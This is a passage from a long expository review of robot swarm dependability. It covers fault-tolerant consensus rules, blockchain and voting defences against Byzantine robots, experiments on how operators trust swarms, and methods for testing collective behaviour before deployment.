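Some faults come and go, such as when a GPS signal fades among buildings. In *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025) had robots set up backup message paths in advance. Each robot compares what it receives by the main and backup paths, and if the differences suggest a fault, it switches to the backup until the fault clears. The method kept formations of 20 robots together with few false alarms, but it assumes that the leader at the top of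 the hierarchy has no faults.

### Ignoring a bad neighbour

A member can also limit the damage without working out which neighbour is bad. Suppose a drone on a heading of 90 degrees has five neighbours that report headings of 88, 90, 91, 92 and 270. The last one is broken or hijacked. If the drone averages all six headings, it gets

$$\frac{90+88+90+91+92+270}{6}\approx 120$$

and turns 30 degrees off course. If it drops the highest and lowest values first, it gets

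$$\frac{90+90+91+92}{4}=90.75$$

This trimmed-average rule is known as W-MSR, short for weighted mean-subsequence-reduced. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks*, set out its steps. The designer chooses a number $F$, the most bad members that the swarm should withstand. At each step, a member looks at the neighbours' values that are higher than its own and discards the $F$ highest, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$. It does the same with the lower values, then averages what remains with its own value, which it never discards. In the example $F$ is 1, so the drone discards 270 and 88. (Headings need extra care near north, where 359 and 1 would average to 180.)

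The drone discards an honest report of 88, which is a small loss. Under plain averaging, a member that never changes its heading can eventually turn the whole group, as a single fixed leader does. Under the trimmed rule, if the network is suitable and no more than $F$ members are bad, the honest members will agree on a value within the range of their starting values. A hijacked drone could still shift the group's heading within that range, but it could not turn the group round.

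A network can have many links and still be unsuitable. Suppose there are two squads of five drones, and each drone is linked to the rest of its squad and to one drone in the other. The first squad is on a heading of 90 degrees and the second on 100. With $F$ set to 1, each drone in the first squad receives four reports of 90 and one of 100, and discards the 100. Each drone in the second squad discards its one report of 90. The squads never agree, although all ten drones report their headings correctly and the network would stay connected after the loss of any four. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) uses an example of this kind to show that ordinary connectivity is the wrong measure.

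The exact requirement applies to every pair of non-overlapping groups within the swarm. Either every member of one group has at least $F+1$ neighbours outside it, or the two groups together contain at least $F+1$ members with that many neighbours outside their own group. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives this condition as necessary and sufficient when up to $F$ members of the whole swarm send false values. The number of pairs to check grows extremely fast with the size of the swarm.

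Lee and Panagou offer a simpler test. The rule works if every honest member always has at least

$$F+\left\lfloor\frac{N}{2}\right\rfloor$$

neighbours, where the brackets mean rounding down. In a swarm of 100 with one bad member, that is 51 neighbours each, compared with six in the neighbour-linked formation described earlier. A network with fewer links may also be safe, but then someone has to do the harder check. Lee and Panagou also designed a controller that keeps robots close enough to have the required number of neighbours without colliding. They tested it only in simulation, and assumed that hijacked robots lie in their messages but otherwise move normally.

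The rule can fail badly if $F$ is too low. Suppose two of the five neighbours, rather than one, give a false report of 270, and the other three report 88, 90 and 91. The drone discards only one of the false values and turns to about 135 degrees. With $F$ set to 2 it would get 90.3, but the network would need more links. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) points out that the members must agree on $F$ in advance, and that a poor estimate can prevent them from reaching agreement.

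Shared faults make any such estimate doubtful. If all the members run the same software, an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over the rest, so the likely number of bad members may be none or all. Trimming also cannot remove an error that affects every member equally. If a magnetic disturbance turns every compass by 20 degrees, the false headings agree with one another, so none stands out.

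The trimmed rule also makes a swarm harder to supervise. An operator who steers through one leader that the other members do not recognise as a leader relies on them to follow a heading that differs from theirs. Under the trimmed rule, they would ignore that leader just as they ignore a hijacked drone. They would also ignore a lone scout that has seen a real danger. To steer the swarm, the operator would need more leaders than the rule can discard, or a signed command that members accept separately.

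Other methods use the operator's judgement to decide which robots should count for less. In *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System*, Pang and Liu simulated six drones, one with a degraded motor. With plain averaging, the faulty drone pulled the group off course, but when the drones gave less weight to a neighbour with a low trust rating, they stayed close to the intended path. *Trust-Aware Behavior Reflection for Robot Swarm Self-Healing* (Jia, 2021) describes a version that also handles sensor errors and wind. With Jia's weights for robots close together, a failed neighbour counts for a fifth as much as a trusted one. In the example with one report of 270 degrees, the drone would then turn to about 97 degrees, which is much better than 120, but the pull returns at every step unless the swarm also isolates the failed robot.

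These methods depend on someone noticing which member is at fault. In one of Pang and Liu's scenarios, only 11 per cent of the people watching picked out the failed drone directly. Jia also assumes that faulty robots are a minority.

### Tests on physical robots

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) also tested a defence against false reports, using up to 24 small, real wheeled robots, in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*. A "Byzantine" robot is one that behaves differently from how it should, whether through a fault or an attack. The robots wandered over a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on what share of it was white. The true answer was 25 per cent, but the Byzantine robots always reported zero.

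The robots kept their shared records on a blockchain, a ledger that every robot holds a copy of and that can be extended only if a majority agrees. Each robot had to pay digital tokens to submit an estimate, which a program on the blockchain compared with the swarm's current average. If the estimate was close enough to the average, the robot earned a reward. Otherwise, the program rejected the estimate and the robot got nothing back. Robots that kept sending false values ran out of tokens and could no longer affect the result.

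With nine bad robots out of 24, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. Averaging all the reports would have given an answer about nine points too low. The bad robots slowed the swarm down because it had to wait for enough valid estimates. The filter also treated some honest robots unfairly. In one long simulation, two of them sent poor estimates at the start and earned far fewer tokens from then on. Supervisors benefit from every robot keeping the whole record, because investigators could recover a mission's history from a single surviving robot.

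Strobel and colleagues acknowledged that cleverer attackers could get round the filter. Three years later, some of the same researchers simulated such an attack in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026). Their bad robots always reported 9 percentage points less than the current average. The filter accepted anything within 10 points, so these reports dragged the average down step by step. The filter also failed when half of the original robots were bad. Those robots pulled the average towards zero early on, and the filter then rejected the correct estimates of honest newcomers.

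Zakir and colleagues replaced the fixed filter with a vote. About every eight minutes, or when a robot raises an alarm, each robot submits a list of suspects, and any robot on at least half the lists has to leave. Each robot can use its own method to pick suspects, so an attacker cannot look up a single threshold and stay just inside it. New robots have to contribute a set number of valid estimates before they can vote.

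That waiting period decided the outcome of one simulation, in which 12 honest robots faced a stream of bad newcomers, with two more arriving each time the swarm removed a robot. When newcomers could vote after one valid estimate, they threw out the honest robots and took over completely. When they needed ten valid estimates, bad robots at times made up as much as 80 per cent of the swarm, but their share later fell below a third. That fall came in the last 15 minutes, when the researchers had stopped adding bad robots, so it does not show that the swarm could have held out indefinitely.

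The votes also removed many honest robots, especially when the bad ones were subtle. This happened partly because the robots treated groups of nearly identical reports as a sign of collusion, and honest robots' reports also become nearly identical as they come to agree on the right answer.

There is still little physical evidence for voting. Zakir and colleagues tested it on eight robots in an arena of one square metre, once for each of four settings, and the number of robots fell in roughly the same way as in simulation. They also propose, but did not test, a division of authority in which people set the voting rules, the conditions for an emergency pause and the kinds of action that need human approval, and robots vote only within those limits.

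Counts of white tiles are also much easier to check than the results of most military tasks. The robots all measure the same floor, so a report far from the average is suspicious. Drones searching different streets should send different reports, and a drone that finds something will send one unlike the rest.

### From one machine to the group, and back

Tests of a single drone cannot show whether a swarm is dependable. Some faults that affect only one machine when it works alone can affect others in a group. A robot whose motors fail can hold back the rest, and a drone with a false heading can mislead neighbours that include it in their average. A swarm can also be more dependable than its individual drones. Drones that each fail one time in ten can complete 999 searches out of 1,000 if there are enough spares.

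A group's reliability also doesn't show that each machine in it is equally reliable. An operator who has seen those 999 successes might send one of the drones out alone, expecting the same reliability, and lose it one time in ten. A group's record may also no longer apply after the group grows. In Bjerknes and Winfield's model, a swarm of 20 robots usually gets past its broken members, but a swarm of 40 of the same robots fails about half the time.

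## How people come to trust or distrust a swarm

An operator rarely knows how likely a swarm is to fail. Usually the operator has watched it work for a while, has seen one or two members fail, and must decide how much to trust the rest. Psychologists have two hypotheses about how people make this judgement. One is component-specific trust, in which people judge each part of a system separately, so a drone that strays loses their trust but its neighbours do not. The other is system-wide trust, in which people judge the system as a whole, so one bad part lowers their trust in the good ones. Researchers call this the pull-down effect, or contagion.

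### One bad gauge

This line of research began with an experiment in Keller and Rice (2009), *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*. Thirty-six people followed a moving target, as if flying an unmanned aircraft, while watching two gauges. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate for the whole system. If they had judged the aids separately, they would have gone on trusting the better one whatever the other did.

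In *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) report that the automated aids were 100, 85 or 75 per cent reliable. They note that the sample was small and came from one university, and that with only two gauges the unreliable aid made up half the system. Later experiments used four gauges and then eight, with one unreliable aid among them, and in both that aid lowered trust in the others. With eight gauges, false alarms lowered trust more than missed faults did. With four, information and feedback about the aids improved people's performance but mostly did not stop them from treating the aids as a single unit.

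Rice and colleagues also found the effect in surveys. They asked Americans to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks drop by mistake and the pilot explains that there is no emergency. These people trusted the masks less than people who imagined an uneventful flight did, and they also had less trust in the aircraft's other automation, including the autopilot and landing gear. A second survey showed the same pattern for a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. Age, gender, income and education did not predict who lost trust in the devices that still worked. The only predictor was how negatively people said they felt when automation fails, which accounted for about a fifth of the variation.

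These failures were imaginary, and people may not behave the way they answer a survey, but the effect also appears in how people behave with drones. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), participants monitored two drones heading to a goal while also managing a collision-avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, participants trusted and used the perfectly reliable one less.

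Not everyone reacts this way. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chung and Yang in which people judged one artificial teammate in the presence of another. Some people's trust in one spilled over to the other, some judged the two separately, and some exaggerated the difference between them, which is called a contrast effect. Spillover was more common than contrast. An average across participants can therefore hide opposite reactions.

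### When one failure should count against the rest

Swarm members often run the same software, so a failure in one can be evidence about the others. The pull-down effect may therefore be reasonable in a swarm, although researchers usually treat it as a mistake. It was a mistake in the gauge experiments, where the bad aid's errors were unrelated to the good aid's reliability.

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the swarm's software is sound, in which case each drone fails on 1 per cent of missions. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is faulty, in which case each drone fails on 20 per cent. Before any flights, the chance that a given drone will fail is 2.9 per cent. If the operator then flies one drone and it fails, Bayes's rule gives the chance that the software is faulty:

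$$\frac{0.1\times 0.2}{0.1\times 0.2+0.9\times 0.01}\approx 69\%$$

The chance that a different drone will fail on its next mission rises to 14 per cent, so the operator has good reason to trust it less, even though it has not failed.

The answer changes if the operator flies several drones at once and exactly one fails. The table assumes that the drones fail independently for a given state of the software.

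| Drones flown, one of which failed | Chance that the software is faulty | Chance that another drone fails next time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 14% |
| 4 | 54% | 11% |
| 20 | 4% | 1.7% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 1.0% |

When one drone in a swarm of 20 or more fails, the operator should end up trusting the others slightly more than before take-off, because the many successes outweigh the one failure. An operator who distrusts 99 drones because one other failed is therefore making a mistake, but the same reaction may be reasonable in a swarm of four.

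How much a drone's failure should reduce trust in the swarm also depends on what caused it. A drone hitting a bird is almost no evidence about the software, even in a small group. An experiment that only measures whether trust fell therefore cannot show whether the drop was justified.

### Swarms that lose members

Most experiments with swarms have studied trust in the group as a whole. In 2020 Capiola and colleagues, whose work Hamdan and colleagues set out to extend, showed people recordings of simulated swarms searching for targets after some of the members had failed. Viewers rated how willing they would be to rely on the swarm in a future search. They were more willing when 5 or 15 per cent had failed than when 20 or 50 per cent had. But the viewers could not steer the swarm, and its performance did not affect their pay.

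Hamdan and colleagues recruited members of the public in an American city, and 23 completed the experiment. Each participant directed swarms of 256 simulated robots in six three-minute searches for 50 targets, and earned ten cents for every target found. One minute into each search, between 5 and 50 per cent of the robots failed. From then on, the participant could change the swarm's heading once, at any time. The researchers treated a long wait before this order as a sign of trust.

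| Robots that failed | Rated trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Willingness to rely on the swarm (1 to 5) | Average wait before steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.67 | 3.60 | 33 seconds |
| 10% | 3.36 | 3.39 | 19 seconds |
| 15% | 3.27 | 3.13 | 25 seconds |
| 20% | 3.41 | 3.37 | 26 seconds |
| 25% | 3.12 | 3.05 | 29 seconds |
| 50% | 3.09 | 3.22 | 14 seconds |

The ratings mostly drifted down as more robots failed, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The lack of significance is only weak evidence that failures do not matter, because the pandemic cut recruitment short. Hamdan and colleagues calculated that, even under favourable assumptions, an effect had to be slightly larger than those they observed to be reliably detected.

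People who rated a swarm as more trustworthy were also more willing to rely on it, with a correlation of 0.35. Neither rating had any clear relation to how long they waited before steering. Stated trust may have little influence on what people do, or the wait may have been a poor measure of trust. Participants could give only one order, so they might have saved it until the swarm neared a no-fly zone, or given it early because they were confident the swarm would obey. The waits also varied widely. When 10 per cent of the robots failed, the average wait was 19 seconds and the standard deviation was 33 seconds, so a few long waits could have raised the average considerably.

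*The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024) reports a later online experiment that found the effect again. People were less willing to rely on swarms with more failed members, even after the researchers controlled for how many targets the swarms had found. People also rated these swarms lower for holding together, avoiding obstacles, finding targets and exploring efficiently. Capiola and colleagues interpret this as support for system-wide trust, because failed members lowered trust in a swarm by more than their effect on its results would explain.

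That interpretation goes a little too far. A swarm that has lost half its members but found just as many targets has fewer spares for its next mission, so a careful operator should rely on it less. The experiment shows that people count visible losses against a swarm separately from its score. To show that failed members lower trust in the healthy ones, researchers would have to ask people about the healthy ones directly, as in the gauge experiments.

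### Fighter pilots with four aircraft

Lyons and colleagues asked about individual machines in an experiment described in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024). Thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired, supervised four unmanned aircraft in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six scenarios, and in four of them one aircraft made an error. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one of the four aircraft to attack a ground target.

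In the study Mator and Piper describe in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, the error was that one aircraft lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report this within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. There were two types of aircraft, "Snake" and "Lion", and each scenario contained either a single type or two aircraft of each. The researchers wanted to know whether a fault in a Snake would damage trust in a Lion less than trust in another Snake.

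The pilots did not trust the reliable aircraft significantly less when another one had erred, which fits component-specific trust. The two types made no significant difference either, though Lyons suspects the scenarios gave pilots little reason to care about them. Pilots reported a higher workload for the unreliable aircraft and a lower one for aircraft they trusted more.

Lyons told Dolan that this was one experiment with a small sample and needs repeating. With 13 pilots, it could easily have missed a modest pull-down effect, just as Hamdan's study of 23 participants could have missed a modest effect of failures. The error was also mild. An aircraft that lags briefly and recovers gives a pilot much less reason to doubt the other aircraft than one that attacks the wrong building.

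Even if the result holds, the experiment differs from the earlier ones in too many ways to identify the cause. The pilots had four aircraft, while Hamdan's participants had 256 robots. The pilots could tell their aircraft apart, which nobody can do with hundreds of dots, and they had long experience of judging aircraft in formation. They also had to judge each aircraft separately to compare the four and pick one, whereas someone who gives a single heading to a whole swarm never has to judge individual robots.

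In the gauge experiments, people could easily distinguish two gauges but still lumped them together, which suggests that being able to tell the parts apart is not enough to make people treat them separately. Group size, expertise and the task remain possible explanations. Researchers could test these separately by giving pilots and novices the same four aircraft and then the same hundred, letting them choose individual machines in some trials but not in others.

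The pilots' judgement was correct in the simulator, where the other three aircraft were reliable, but it might be wrong for real aircraft that share software. In the earlier example, one failure among four drones should raise the expected failure rate of the others from 2.9 to 11 per cent, so a pilot who trusted them as much as before would be trusting them too much.

### What people judge a group by

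People watching a swarm often cannot tell how well it is doing. For example, a search swarm may find few targets because it is searching badly or because there are few to find. Nam, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Trust in Human Control of Swarms via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that people therefore tend to base their decisions on the swarm's physical characteristics rather than its performance.

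Hamdan and colleagues mention that the area a swarm covers, measured as if a string were stretched round its outermost members, has helped predict trust in earlier work. This cue can easily mislead. If 100 drones fly in a ten-by-ten block and the 64 in the interior drop out, the outline stays the same. If one healthy drone flies off to inspect something, the outline stretches and the swarm may seem to be breaking up. False satellite signals that shift every drone by the same distance leave the formation looking perfect.

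Nam and colleagues used these visible features to build a model of an operator's trust. The model infers from a demonstration of the operator's behaviour which states of the swarm the operator seems to favour, then predicts trust from the swarm's current state. *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms with Varied Levels* (Nam, Walker and colleagues, 2020) reports that versions for different degrees of autonomy reduced the prediction error of an existing model by up to 39.6 per cent. An interface could use such a model to detect that an operator is losing confidence, but the model does not predict whether the swarm deserves the operator's trust.

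Appearance seems to matter less when people can see results for themselves. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Swarm Motion on Human Trust* (Abu-Aisheh, Suneesh and colleagues, 2025) describes 20 trials in which newcomers used a cloakroom run by a robot swarm. The robots moved either in a tidy grid or in a looser, adaptive way. The researchers kept performance the same in both versions and studied people's reactions with questionnaires and eye tracking. The style of movement affected how predictable the swarm seemed, but performance and reliability were the main influences on trust.

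Cloakroom customers can easily judge the service because they know whether they got the right coat back, but the operator of a reconnaissance swarm may never learn what it missed. The trials also deliberately kept performance equal across both versions, so they are better evidence that movement mattered little than that performance mattered most.

Feedback also had a strong effect in a military simulation described in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025). Scielzo and Lin's employer, the training company CAE, funded the work. Fourteen military pilots and 14 novices each flew four missions against air defences in an F-16 simulator while controlling four unmanned aircraft. The unmanned aircraft combined their sensor readings into a confidence score for each of five possible targets, some of which were decoys. After each decision to attack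 or ignore a target, participants learned whether they had been right. They could rate their trust from 1 to 5 at any time during the mission.

Trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions where the scores were accurate throughout or only at the start, and 2.37 in the two where they were wrong throughout or only at the start. Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchored trust and that a later change made no significant difference. Their design makes this hard to confirm, because the mixed mission that started accurately was also more accurate overall. Its first three scores were right and its last two wrong, while in the other mixed mission the first three were wrong and the last two right. But the difference was only one score, and trust differed significantly between the two missions, so first impressions probably played a part.

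Participants in this experiment mainly saw one combined score. They could check it by opening each aircraft's readings, but those who didn't had no basis for trusting one aircraft more than another. A display that merges many members' reports into one answer may therefore lead operators towards system-wide trust.

Another experiment suggests that people judge swarms partly as they judge other people. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026) showed 90 people simulated teams of ten robots looking for a hidden area. A robot that found the area sent its location to nearby robots for up to 16 seconds, then went there itself. The researchers created 125 versions of the team by varying the robots' speed, their distance from one another and how long they shared the location. Observers rated how warm and competent each team seemed, and how much they would like it as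 a teammate.

Observers rated teams as warmer when the robots shared the target's location for longer, and spoke of robots helping others before going to the target themselves. Teams that spread out more seemed more competent, possibly because they looked better at exploring. Speed affected neither rating. In a statistical model of which teams people preferred, rated competence had a weight of 0.92, rated warmth 0.74, and the time the team took 0.12.

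These weights understate how much performance matters. A fast team may also look competent, and the model counts any preference that arises this way as an effect of competence, so the 0.12 for performance covers only the remaining effect. The same observers gave all three ratings one after another, which tends to make ratings agree. Observers may also want a team as a partner without being willing to depend on it when it could fail.

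In a second experiment, 16 people each controlled one of the ten robots and earned 50 pence for every successful round. Teams that observers had rated highly still got higher ratings overall, but the gaps narrowed as ratings fell for the best-rated teams and rose for the worst-rated ones. Miyauchi and colleagues attribute this change to taking part. Some of it could be chance, because teams picked for unusually high or low ratings tend to score closer to the average when they are rated again.

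Military designers risk building a swarm that gains trust through pleasing behaviour unrelated to its task. Robots that keep an even spacing and frequently signal to one another may look capable and cooperative even while they misidentify what they find.

### How trust changes what supervisors do

Trust matters for oversight because it affects how closely people check the swarm. In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) had 32 people supervise a drone swarm that looked for objects and recommended whether to collect each one. The researchers varied how often the recommendations were right. When the swarm was more reliable, people accepted more of its correct recommendations but rejected fewer of its wrong ones. They took about the same time to respond either way.

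The statistical analysis suggests that reliability raised trust, which in turn led people to accept more of the swarm's recommendations. The researchers did not vary trust independently of reliability, so the analysis cannot rule out that something else, such as habit, produced part of the effect.

As a swarm improves, its operator can therefore become less careful, and sometimes accepts more mistakes than before. Suppose a swarm makes 100 recommendations and 30 are wrong. An operator who catches 80 per cent of the mistakes lets six through. If engineers improve the swarm so that only ten recommendations are wrong, but the operator relaxes and catches only 30 per cent of them, seven get through. The operator would have to catch at least 40 per cent to do no worse than before. Hussein and colleagues' finding is a reason not to assume that an approval step stays as effective as the swarm improves,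 though it does not mean that the total number of accepted mistakes will always rise.

*Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots with Varied Levels* (Nam, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways of directing a swarm that searched for targets. A person chose the swarm's headings in the manual version, and a search algorithm chose them in the autonomous version. In the mixed version, control passed between the person and the algorithm when performance declined. Operators changed the degree of autonomy when their trust in the swarm was low, and they generally preferred less autonomy.

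Taking over makes sense if the operator can do better than the swarm, but in experiments by Kolling and colleagues, simple swarms in open terrain did better without an operator. An operator who takes control out of distrust may therefore make the search worse, and may blame the swarm for the result.

Nam and colleagues found that trust followed performance more closely when people only watched the swarm. They attribute this to better awareness of the situation, and note that the finding contradicts earlier work. The finding might help explain why failures affected trust in Capiola's 2020 experiment, where people watched recordings, but had no significant effect in Hamdan's, where participants steered. Someone who is steering has to work out whether the swarm or their last order caused a poor result. But Hamdan's experiment had few participants, which is an equally good explanation.

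Some researchers want to use the operator's trust to control the swarm. A project at the University of Southampton plans to record operators' brain activity while they use a drone swarm to look for casualties. The brain produces a distinctive electrical signal when a person notices undesirable behaviour, and the researchers hope to estimate trust from this signal. The swarm would get more autonomy when trust is high, and the operator could pilot the drones by hand when it is low.

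A system that adjusts a swarm's autonomy to the operator's trust is only as good as the operator's judgement. If the operator trusts a faulty swarm, the system will give it more freedom just when the operator is least likely to catch its mistakes. A swarm whose results are hard to see could gain autonomy simply by flying in good order. It would be safer to let low trust reduce autonomy but to require separate evidence of reliability before increasing it.

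Measuring trust from bodily signals is also difficult. Scielzo and Lin tried a wrist sensor, but the metal shell of the simulator blocked much of the signal. They found a statistically significant change in heart rate around the moments when pilots learned whether a decision had been right. But the average change was far smaller than the ordinary variation, so one could learn almost nothing about a pilot's trust from a single reading. They recommend instead using such measurements to adjust how much information the display gives the operator when trust seems too high or too low.

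### Repairing trust, and whether to repair it

A supervisor who loses trust in a whole swarm because of one faulty drone may intervene needlessly or abandon a mission that was going well. In *Trust Repair in Human-Swarm Teams*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019) assume that people and swarms need an appropriate level of trust to work together. One way to repair trust is to repair the swarm. In *Trust-Aware Behavior Reflection for Robot Swarm Self-Healing*, Liu, Jia and colleagues do this by having members follow trusted neighbours and isolate failed ones, which worked in simulation.

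If the correction works, the swarm deserves more trust than before, and a supervisor who sees it recover has good reason to regain confidence. But if healthy members quickly cover for a failing one, the supervisor may not learn that the swarm has one fewer spare, or that the same part is about to wear out in others. The display would need to report the fault even after the swarm has dealt with it.

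A second approach tries to repair the person's trust after a failure. In *Trust Repair in Human-Agent Teams*, Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues tested four ways for a single artificial teammate to restore trust after letting its partner down, in a task that resembled a first-person shooter game. The strategies involved explaining what had happened and expressing regret. It is not obvious how to apply this to a swarm of 256 robots, because someone would have to decide whether the apology comes from the faulty robot or the whole group. An apology from the group might encourage people to blame all of it.

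A more basic objection is that raising trust isn't the same as calibrating it. An expression of regret doesn't make the next failure less likely, so if it restores an operator's trust in a swarm that is still faulty, the operator is worse off than before. An explanation can help, but only if it leads people to trust the swarm more in some situations and less in others.

Suppose a drone crashes during a search at dusk. If the cause was a worn bearing, and mechanics have checked the bearings on all the other drones, the operator should trust the rest about as much as before. If the cause was software that mistakes long shadows for walls, the operator should trust every drone less at dusk and about as much as before at noon. The two explanations may be equally clear and reassuring in tone, so a good test of trust repair would include swarms that are still faulty and count any rise in people's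 trust in them as a failure.

Capiola and colleagues recommend that designers show both how well a swarm is performing and what condition it is in, so that people don't abandon a swarm that still works or rely on one that doesn't. In the dusk example, the display might mark when and where the fault could recur. However, *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, a systematic review of 55 articles, found very little guidance for designers, although trust was one of the field's five main themes.

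### Who and what the experiments leave out

No experiment described here tested ordinary soldiers who would have to rely on a swarm in the field. The fighter pilots came closest, but they supervised only four aircraft. Most other participants were students, online volunteers or members of the public. Scielzo and Lin found that pilots were generally more inclined to trust technology than novices were, but the pilots were also 17 years older on average, which could explain some of the difference. Either way, results from one group may not apply to the other.

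The stakes were also low, since Hamdan's participants could earn at most five dollars from the targets in each search. Such experiments do not show how people would judge a swarm whose mistakes could kill them, their colleagues or civilians. Danger might make an operator check more carefully, or leave so little time that the operator accepts whatever the swarm recommends.

Almost no research on trust in swarms has used large real ones. Abbass and Mostaghim (2025), in *The road forward with swarm systems*, note that most research on how people interact with swarms uses simulations with simple autonomy, and that the findings may not carry over to more capable systems. A simulated swarm is also fully visible on a screen, whereas a real one may be out of sight and its displayed positions out of date, as happened in the OFFSET exercises. The two operators in those exercises knew their system far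 better than any participant in the trust experiments, but two people's recollections are not enough to establish how trust usually develops.

Short experiments also need frequent failures to produce results. The bad aid in the eight-gauge experiment was wrong 30 per cent of the time, and no armed force would knowingly field a weapon that erred so often. If a swarm made a serious mistake on one mission in 1,000, a participant who flew six missions would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of seeing one. An operator who flew one mission a day for a year would still have about a 69 per cent chance of never seeing a serious mistake, and might by then have stopped checking for them.

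## How collective behaviour is tested before use

A serious mistake may be so rare that an operator could fly daily missions for a year without seeing it, so testers have to look for it before anyone uses the swarm. Testing each member separately is not enough, because the group's behaviour also depends on the number of members, the distances between them, delays in their messages and their surroundings.

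Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues (2026), in *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, ran the same control program on tabletop robots, small drones and human-sized wheeled robots. In one routine the robots repeatedly spread out from the centre and came back. A cycle took 7.6 seconds on the wheeled robots, 12.0 on the tabletop robots and 26.9 on the drones. Every robot ran the program correctly, but the program counted steps instead of seconds. A cycle took about 158 steps on both the wheeled robots and the drones, but the wheeled robots ran 21 steps a second and the drones 5.9. In another routine, which set a distance between neighbouring robots, the tabletop robots stood almost still, the wheeled ones formed a slowly drifting lattice and the drones never settled.

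Existing robot safety standards would not catch this kind of difference because, as Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *AERoS*, the standards cover individual robots and not what emerges in a group. Engineers have no general method for predicting a group's behaviour from its members' rules. According to Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, there is also no general method for working out what each robot should do to produce a desired group behaviour, though methods exist for special cases.

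### Too many cases to test

Suppose each member is always in one of four modes: searching, following, returning or waiting. Ten members then have

$$4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$$

joint states, and every extra member multiplies the number by four. If testers spent one second on each state, they would need 12 days for ten members and about 35,000 years for twenty. This leaves out positions, battery levels and delayed messages, as well as the order in which the states occur.

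If the members are identical, testers can record only how many are in each mode, and not which ones. The number of states for $N$ members is then

$$\binom{N+3}{3}$$

which is 286 for ten members and 176,851 for a hundred. But a model of this kind has lost track of who is where, so nobody can use it to check whether two particular drones will collide. Models that stay close to each robot's real program grow much faster. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites earlier experiments in which checking them was feasible only for fewer than four robots.

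### Keeping robots away from a fire exit

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, applied several methods to one requirement. Five robots had to find containers in a mock public cloakroom 3.7 metres square and carry them to a delivery area. No robot was allowed into a red zone in front of the fire exit, and only one at a time was allowed into an amber zone around it. A military swarm might have similar zones around a hospital.

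The requirement has to be specific enough to measure. With "Do not obstruct the exit", testers would disagree about what counts as obstruction. The amber rule is also a requirement on the group, because two robots can break it together when neither would break it alone. Percentages need particular care because their effect depends on the size of the swarm. The same researchers required that fewer than 10 per cent of the robots stand still outside the delivery area, which allows nine stationary robots there in a swarm of 100 but none in a swarm of five.

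**Model checking** uses software to explore every possible run of a mathematical model. It either proves that the requirement holds in the model or finds a run that breaks it. Here it found a run in which a robot was in the red zone at the eleventh step. No other method covers every case, but the proof applies only to the model. The researchers built their model from averaged simulation results, so any mistakes in the simulators carried over into it, and averaging over 1,000 runs can hide a rare event.

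**Mass simulation** shows only what happens in the runs tried, and it relies on the simulator being realistic. The researchers ran 1,000 simple simulations, in which robots recognised every object perfectly and containers vanished on delivery. They also ran ten detailed simulations, which included friction and sensor noise and used the same code as the real robots. Even if none of the 1,000 simple runs had failed, the true failure rate could have been as high as about 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

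Trials with real machines don't rely on the simulator's assumptions, but they are expensive, so the researchers ran only five. Every method showed that the swarm broke the requirement, but the methods gave different estimates of how badly.

| Average time per 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
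| One robot in the amber zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

The largest relative gap was in the time robots spent together in the amber zone, which was four times as long in reality. With so few trials, some of this gap could be due to chance. Five successful trials would also be weak evidence of safety, because they would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent.

The agreement between methods is only weak evidence of their reliability. The robots wandered at random and were not programmed to avoid the exit, so almost any method would have found a violation. A swarm that nearly always keeps clear of the exit would be a harder test. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest putting a radio beacon at the exit, programming the robots to avoid it, and repeating the whole process.

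**Monitoring during use** was not part of these trials but would be the natural last step. Software could raise an alarm whenever a second robot entered the amber zone. This requires no prediction, but it does require accurate positions, and the tracking cameras in the trials lost one robot for 22.8 seconds. The response to an alarm would also need testing. A robot stopped in the red zone would block the exit, so the software would have to send it away before it got there.

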